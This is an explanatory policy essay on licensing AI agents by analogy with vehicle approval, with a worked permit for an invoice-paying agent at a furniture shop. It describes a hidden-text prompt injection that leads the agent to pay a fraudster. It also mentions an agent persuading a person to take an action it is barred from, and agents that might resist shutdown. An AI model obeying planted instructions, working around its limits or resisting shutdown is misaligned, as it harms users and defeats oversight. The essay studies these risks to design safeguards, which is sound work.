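In January 2026, Singapore's media and technology authority, IMDA, published a framework specifically for agents, the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. It advises organisations to assess the risks first and to limit which tools and data an agent can reach. It also advises them to name the people who are accountable, decide which actions need a person's approval, test the agent before use and monitor it afterwards. For the furniture shop, this could mean a payment limit of €500 and a rule that the owner confirms every new bank account.

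This advice is sensible and covers the settings that a review of the model would miss. But it is voluntary, and an organisation that follows it receives no permit. In February 2026 the American standards institute NIST began work on standards for agents, including their security and identity, and these are also voluntary. Britain's AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with developers, and Japan's 2025 AI law requires no approval and sets no penalties.

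| Measure | Model or use? | Prior approval? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utah's pilots | Use, for one company | Yes, for a supervised trial | Running |
| US federal testing framework | Model | Voluntary, though perhaps hard to refuse | Finalised in August |
| MONITOR Act | Model | Yes, before release | Bill |
| SAFE AI Act | Model | Testing before any deployment; government can block | Discussion draft |
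| FRONTIER Act | Model | No general licence; government can block | Revised bill |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Model | No | Commission can enforce since August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Use | Mostly the provider's own assessment | Postponed to December 2027 or later |
| Singapore's framework | Use | Voluntary guidance | Published in January 2026 |

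## Which parts of vehicle approval could be used to license AI agents?

A regulator could use parts of vehicle approval to build most of a permit for an AI agent with a well-defined job, such as paying a shop's invoices. Most of these parts don't work for an agent that may do whatever its user asks. Each part depends on some fact about cars or roads, and only some of those facts have an equivalent in software.

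The table gives a verdict on ten mechanisms for an agent with a defined job.

| Mechanism | Verdict | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| Named responsible entity | Carries over in changed form | A registry replaces the number plate |
| Limits on the domain | Carries over in changed form | Tools, payees and amounts replace roads and weather |
| Safe stop | Carries over in changed form | Each job needs its own stop state |
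| Staged release | Carries over | The permit caps the number of customers |
| Safety case | Carries over for narrow jobs only | Must cover deliberate attacks |
| Human supervisor | Carries over in changed form | A person approves a few listed actions |
| Compulsory insurance with quick payment | Fails, unless the possible loss has a cap | Insurer covers a known maximum |
| Incident reports | Carries over in changed form | Regular checks replace visible crashes |
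| Re-approval after updates | Carries over in changed form | Automatic retests replace most prior approvals |
| Restriction short of suspension | Carries over | Outside services can enforce it |

### Who answers for the agent?

The law can make a company responsible for what an AI agent does. But an agent has no number plate, so strangers need another way to identify that company.

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "identity binding" for the missing link between an agent and a person or company, and compares it to licence plates. A system would verify the person or company and then tie the agent's actions to them. In the version that AI Frontiers published, a registry gives the agent an identifier that reveals nothing by itself, but an injured party can use it to trace whoever is behind the agent. The registry would also have to track agents that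 split, merge or exist for only 20 milliseconds. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends a separate identifier for each running copy, so that investigators can tell identical agents apart.

Other proposals would record more than a name. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) would register what the agent has authority to do, and would block or escalate any act outside that authority. Werbach (2026), in *Agents, Inc*, borrows from company law instead of road law. The top tier of his three-tier regime requires a surety bond, which guarantees money for claims. Companies could register voluntarily to gain legal protections.

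Voluntary registration would help honest companies prove who they are, but fraudsters would not register. An unregistered agent is also harder to spot than a car without plates, because its emails look like any others. Registration therefore needs to be a condition for using something agents need, such as a payment service.

*An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) notes that few legal systems hold people liable for acts they could neither foresee nor prevent. Users may therefore be hard to hold liable for what their agents do, since they increasingly give them instructions as vague as "go make $1 million". Britain avoids a similar problem with driverless vehicles because a company accepts responsibility for the driving in return for authorisation. A company selling an AI agent could do the same, provided the agent's job is narrow enough for the company to predict the risks.

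The user should keep some responsibility too. Interface warns that users might otherwise deploy very autonomous agents carelessly.

### Limits that work even if the agent fails

An agent can run anywhere, so a permit has to limit its job instead of its location. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* proposes defining an AI system's operational design domain partly by its application. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) applies the idea to finance and lists 52 possible uses, including payments. An agent should notice when a request falls outside its assessed domain and then halt, refuse or ask for help.

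A robotaxi's own software has to keep it inside its approved area, but an agent's limits can be enforced by the services it uses. If a payment service refuses every transfer above €1,000, the limit holds even when a fraudster has completely fooled the agent. In this respect, agents are easier to control than cars. Desai (2026) makes a related argument, that ordinary software architecture already addresses several worries about agents. In a client-server system, for example, the server decides which of the client's requests to accept.

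Limits on amounts, payees and tools therefore carry over very well to AI agents. Limits on subject matter are weaker, because the agent or another model has to judge whether an email is "about invoices".

*Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes how far an agent acts without approval from how much its tools let it change. A permit could restrict either one. The more an agent's tools let it change, the more often it should pause for approval.

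### Stopping halfway through a job

Stopping is a workable fallback for vehicles because a car at the roadside is usually safe. An agent can stop at any moment, but it may leave a job half done, such as ordering chairs without paying the deposit that reserves them. The permit therefore has to define a safe stop for each job.

For an agent that makes payments, the safe default is not to pay, because a late payment usually costs a reminder fee, while a payment to a fraudster may be impossible to recover. *Relational Archetypes* (Lorente, Oueslati and Staes-Polet, 2026) points out that designers made driverless vehicles defensive because the vehicles cannot fully understand their surroundings, and suggests that comparing agents with these vehicles could help set design goals for agents. But the cautious choice depends on the job. If an agent reorders insulin for a pharmacy, doing nothing may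 be dangerous.

Someone must also be able to stop the agent from outside. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) notes that shutting an agent down may be expensive if a lot depends on it, and that some agents may be able to resist. A payment service, for example, can cancel an agent's access without the agent's cooperation.

The damage an agent does can sometimes be undone, unlike the damage from a car crash. Chan and colleagues propose "rollbacks" that would work much as banks reverse fraudulent payments. Because easy reversals could make developers and users careless, they suggest that users could pay a premium or part of the loss.

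### Growing in stages, and shrinking again

Staged release works for driverless vehicles because a company can start with a few closely watched vehicles and add more after seeing the results. Agents can be released the same way, as Utah's prescribing pilots show. But a software company could go from 50 customers to 50,000 overnight, so the permit has to state a maximum number of customers.

*The Digital Apprentice* (2026) proposes granting an AI agent autonomy one skill at a time. The agent gains autonomy only with evidence that it is competent and a recorded decision by a person, but loses it automatically when quality drops. This asymmetry is sensible because an unjustified promotion could cost a lot of money, while demoting an agent unnecessarily wastes some of the user's time.

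Restrictions short of suspension may work even better for agents than for vehicles. California could bar Waymo from freeways because one company controlled the whole fleet. An authority could similarly lower an agent's payment limit from €1,000 to €200 for every customer within minutes, while the agent keeps working. If users run a downloaded model on their own computers, no company controls all the copies, but payment services could still apply the lower limit to any copy they recognise.

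### What would the evidence look like?

A shuttle's maker can write a safety case because it can list the main hazards, such as fog, and test the shuttle against each one. A developer can also list the main hazards for an agent that pays invoices, such as duplicate invoices, changed bank details and hidden instructions, but not for an agent that does whatever its user asks. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) shows how an agent with a narrow task could be certified. It defines an "operational envelope" of permitted actions, subject areas and rules that must always hold, generates test scenarios for it, and ties the resulting certificate to one version of the agent.

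*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* adapts the safety case into an "autonomy case". The paper distinguishes five levels of autonomy by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. The developer submits the agent with evidence that it will not act above a certain level. An outside body then runs private tests and issues a certificate. One way to find the agent's level is to let it attempt a set of tasks alone, then add human help round by round until it reaches the required success rate.

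The furniture shop's owner would learn from such a certificate how often to expect questions, but not whether the agent pays the right supplier. An agent that asks before every payment can still recommend paying a forged invoice. Proving that an agent never exceeds its level also takes as much evidence as proving that any other failure is rare.

The certifier also has to be trustworthy. Chan and colleagues give the example of TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. One study found that websites with its seal were less trustworthy than those without it. As a safeguard, a public authority can make the final decision, as the KBA does in Germany.

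*Driver's licenses for autonomous systems* (Pfotenhauer, Wentland and colleagues, 2026) suggests that familiar routines such as driving exams may build more trust than technical checklists. That may well be true, but TRUSTe shows that people can trust a seal that involves very little checking, so an agent's exam results should be public.

### A supervisor who is rarely needed

Remote assistants can look after many vehicles because each one seldom needs help, and a glance at the camera is often enough to decide what it should do. But AI agents work faster, and checking what they did may take as long as doing it. Kolt quotes three law professors who see a basic problem in relying on people to monitor systems "designed to improve on human performance". *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* warns of "rubber stamping", in which bored users approve everything.

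Suppose an agent makes 300,000 payments a month for 5,000 firms. Checking each one for two minutes would take 10,000 hours a month, the work of about 60 full-time employees. If only 1% of the payments go to a new or changed bank account, checking just those would take 100 hours, less than one full-time job.

The person should handle the cases where they can find out something the agent can't. For example, a shop owner can phone a supplier and ask whether its bank account has really changed. Other AI systems could monitor the other cases. Kolt calls this approach promising but risky, because the monitors can fail in the same ways as the agents.

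### Insurance without a claims history

Insurers can price motor cover because most crashes are independent of one another and they have decades of claims to learn from. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) finds that neither is true of AI agents. Three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments, so one defect could cause losses across many deployments at once. Agents also change too fast for insurers to price cover from past claims.

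Ordinary business policies now cover most of the risk from AI agents, but they were not priced for it, and insurers have begun to exclude it. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) similarly describes traditional insurers adopting broad exclusions while specialists cover only narrow risks. If a law required insurance for every agent today, many companies might be unable to buy it.

A cap on payments changes this, because the insurer then knows the most it could lose. Interface favours having the insurer pay quickly, as in Britain's rules for vehicles. This could work even better for wrong payments than for injuries, because a wrong payment has an exact value. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) would set a minimum level of insurance and let premiums rise with how much an agent can do by itself. *Acting with AI* warns that insurance can encourage carelessness unless liability depends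 on verified limits, and a cap that the payment service enforces is easy to verify.

Trout and colleagues think insurers could use test results in place of missing claims data, and could provide billions in cover by 2030 if the industry cooperates. Several of them work for insurers or for a company that specialises in AI insurance, so they have an interest in this market, though they also acknowledge that it is currently weak.

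### Reports and updates

Few of an agent's mistakes are as visible as a crash, so a permit has to require regular checks as well as reports. According to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), investigators need activity logs, documentation of the system and information about its tools. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) calls it an open question which details a report must contain. It also warns that reports could leak data or help attackers, so they need protection against tampering.

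The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* argues that the EU's reporting duty has important limits, and that even major failures can fall outside it. It cites the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face and a breach of an Australian government health portal in June as signs that incidents could go unreported.

Updates to AI agents are harder to control than updates to vehicles. A vehicle's maker decides when to change its software, but the company selling an invoice agent may rent its model from a developer that can change it at any time. Under Germany's rule that KBA must approve every change, the agent would have to stop whenever the developer fixed something. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* proposes requiring a new certificate when an agent's tools or surroundings change, with a faster procedure for minor changes.

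A list like California's would suit agents better. It would require approval for a new tool, a higher spending limit or a switch to a different model. For smaller changes, the company could rerun all the tests overnight, which no vehicle maker can do on real roads. The model's developer would also have to keep the old version available for a few weeks, so that customers don't depend on the new one before anyone has tested it.

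### A permit for paying invoices

Suppose a software company offers small firms an agent that reorders stock and pays invoices. The furniture shop is one of its first 50 customers. A permit could have these terms:

| Term | Condition |
|---|---|
| Entity | The software company answers for every order and payment, even if the model or the payment service caused the mistake |
| Tools | Invoice mailbox, stock list, approved suppliers' order forms and one payment service; no web browsing, running code or starting other agents |
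| Payees | Only suppliers the owner has approved; for a new or changed bank account, the owner phones the supplier and the payment waits 24 hours |
| Spending cap | €1,000 per payment and €12,000 a month per firm, enforced by the payment service |
| Stop state | No new orders or payments; unsent payments stay on hold; the owner gets a list of bills and due dates |
| Log | Every message read, tool used and payment made, with the agent's version, in a form nobody can alter; kept for three years |
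| Supervisor | A trained employee who can stop the agent for one firm or for all, and who answers owners within an hour during business hours |
| Insurance | The insurer refunds a wrong payment within ten working days and then recovers the money; cover of at least €600,000 |
| Reporting | Within 24 hours for money sent to a wrong account or leaked data; monthly totals of payments and errors |
| Growth | No more than 50 firms until the authority agrees |

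The insurance figure is the most that the agent could pay out in a month, 50 times €12,000.

Now a fraudster tries the hidden-text trick, and the agent submits a payment to his bank account. The payment service does not recognise the account, so it holds the money. The shop's owner phones the supplier on a number he already has, and the fraud fails. The shop loses nothing, but the company still has to find out why its agent obeyed the hidden text.

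The permit is less effective against an approved supplier that adds 3% to every invoice. The amounts are small and the account is correct, so neither the cap nor the list of payees stops the overcharge. The company's monthly check has to compare each invoice with the agreed price, which ordinary accounting software can do.

### What 3,000 clean payments prove

In the first month, each of the 50 firms pays 60 invoices, or 3,000 in total. An accountant checks every one, which takes about 100 hours at two minutes each. The accountant finds no serious error, which the permit defines as money sent to the wrong party or an overpayment of more than €100.

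By the 3/*n* rule, the authority can be 95% confident that the rate of serious errors is below about one in 1,000. For the furniture shop, that means at most one such error every 17 months on average, which many owners would accept. But if the company expanded to 5,000 firms at once, it would make 300,000 payments a month. The same rate would allow up to 300 serious errors a month and, with the cap of €1,000, losses of up to €300,000.

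Growing to 500 firms first would limit the risk to about 30 serious errors in the second month. If that month's 30,000 payments are also clean, the upper bound on the serious error rate falls to about one in 10,000, so growing to 5,000 firms would again risk about 30 errors a month. Growing tenfold each time therefore keeps the possible number of errors steady, as long as someone checks the payments.

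One serious error among the first 3,000 payments would weaken the bound to about one in 630. The calculation also assumes each payment is an independent test, but we learn little more from 40 nearly identical invoices from one timber merchant than from the first few. It does not cover fraud either. Testers should attack the agent before approval, but the list of payees and the cap matter more because they work even if an attack succeeds.

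### "Run my business"

The shop's owner now wants a long holiday and tells the same agent to run the business, which means answering customers, setting prices, renting a warehouse and hiring a driver.

The list of tools does little to limit the agent once it includes email, which the agent needs, because the agent can email people and ask them to do almost anything. An earlier version of Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2025) cites the example of an agent that is barred from taking an action but persuades a person to take it. The agent may also try to start other agents to share the work. Under the common law of agency, a human agent can generally appoint a subagent only with the principal's consent or in an emergency. The owner's instruction is vague, so it is unclear whether he has consented.

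The list of payees also fails, because a business often deals with new suppliers, couriers and landlords. Either the agent has to wait for the owner to approve each new payee, even when he is on holiday, or the owner approves them all without checking.

The spending cap still limits what the agent pays, but not what it can commit the shop to paying later. If the agent signs a five-year lease at €3,000 a month, each payment is below the €12,000 cap, but the shop owes €180,000 in total. The insurer can therefore no longer calculate the largest possible loss.

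The agent has no obvious stop state either, because if it stops, the driver goes unpaid and customers wait for their chairs. The supervisor cannot easily help, because it is hard to tell whether cutting the price of a table was a mistake. Kolt gives running an online shop as an example of work whose quality is hard to evaluate.

The 3/*n* rule fails for the same reason. The authority could count 3,000 decisions, but choosing a font and signing a lease are not comparable, and nobody can say which were serious errors until much later.

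The responsible entity, the log, and the duty to report thefts and data leaks could be used to license AI agents. They are worth having because they let a victim find someone to sue. But together they amount to a register of agents, much like Texas's authorisation for driverless vehicles, and provide little evidence that the agents are safe.

Some writers propose a new kind of company for such agents. *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026) describes a plan to try one in a regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial. The CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* argues that, without a registered entity that has assets, there may be no legal answer to the question "Which AI did it?" Such a company could give the landlord someone to sue, if it has enough money, but it would not show that the agent can run a shop.

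A regulator could instead license the agent for separate jobs within the business, such as paying invoices and scheduling deliveries, and leave the rest to the owner. This would preserve much of the permit approach, but the jobs can interact. An agent allowed to both set prices and order stock could sell tables below cost and then order more to meet the demand, without breaking the limits on either job.

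### The case against licensing

One objection is that permits favour large companies. If testing and paperwork cost €200,000, a company with 10,000 customers pays €20 per customer, while a newcomer with 100 pays €2,000. The authority could reduce this disadvantage by providing a shared set of tests and asking for less evidence when the spending cap is low. An agent that only reads accounts might need no permit at all. Small companies would still bear a heavier burden, which is a good reason to require permits for only a few kinds of job.

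Another objection, which seems right, is that nobody can certify a general-purpose system. Chan and colleagues say some properties may be extremely difficult to verify, and that certificates could then create a false sense of security. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) adds that applying identical standards to very different agents creates either unnecessary barriers or dangerous gaps. But the objection does not apply to a permit for one job. An authority can likewise approve a shuttle for a three-kilometre route without proving that it could drive everywhere.

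Critics can also argue that liability law is enough. Courts already have rules on negligence, contracts and defective products, and Interface accepts that tort law covers AI in principle. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, a California statute now prevents defendants from arguing that an AI caused the harm autonomously. Relying on lawsuits also avoids the cost of examining thousands of harmless agents in advance.

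This argument is convincing for an agent that books restaurant tables. It is weaker when the victim doesn't notice the loss, cannot find out who ran the agent, or has lost too little to justify paying a lawyer. *AI Identity* (2026) reports that no jurisdiction has yet established a liability framework for autonomous agents. Reed and colleagues find that supervision after the event becomes ineffective for managing the risks of autonomous AI. Countries can combine approval in advance with compensation afterwards, as Germany and Britain do for driverless vehicles.

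Enforcement across borders is a harder problem. Police can stop an unapproved car in the street, but an unlicensed agent may run in another country, or on a laptop with a downloaded model. Authorities would have to act through services that the agent needs. Banks and payment services, which already need licences to operate, could refuse large automatic payments from agents without a permit.

This would work fairly well for ordinary businesses, whose suppliers want to be paid through a bank, so a permit can make honest companies safer. It would do little to stop criminals. AI Frontiers warns that strict limits on payments could push agents towards cryptocurrencies, where transactions are irreversible and oversight is weak. Payment services would also have to recognise agents, which is difficult when an agent logs in with its owner's password.

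### License the model or the job?

A regulator could license the general-purpose model, as the MONITOR Act would, or the job a company uses it for, as Utah does in its pilots. Hadfield (2026) proposes separate registration regimes for advanced models and for autonomous agents.

Examining the model is the better way to find dangers that exist whatever the agent's job, such as the ability to break into computers. An authority would have only a few developers to examine, and fixing one model helps every company that uses it. If the developer plans to let anyone download the model, an examination before release may be the only chance to act, because nobody can recall the copies. But examining the model reveals little about the furniture shop's agent, whose risks depend on which tools it has, whom it can pay and how much it can spend.

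Those are better tested job by job. An authority can define a serious error for invoices and count payments, which it cannot do for "AI" in general. The disadvantage is that there are many jobs to cover. *An Economy of AI Agents* suggests an equivalent to occupational licensing for fields such as law, finance and critical infrastructure. That would give the decision to regulators who already know what counts as a serious mistake in their field, as Utah did when it involved the agency that licenses doctors.

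Licensing only the job would not be enough, because the company with the permit may be unable to inspect or change the model. Reed and colleagues therefore want regulation to extend to companies further up the supply chain, which have much of the knowledge and control. The EU's AI Act has rules for both models and uses, but *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that it is still ill-suited to agents, partly because it relies on industry to regulate itself and partly because of how it divides monitoring and enforcement.

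The two examinations could fit together the way the work of KBA and the states does in Germany. KBA's approval states what surroundings a shuttle can handle, and a model's approval could similarly state how often the model obeyed hidden instructions in standard tests. The payments regulator could then decide whether that rate is acceptable for an agent with a €1,000 limit and a list of approved payees, without examining the model again.
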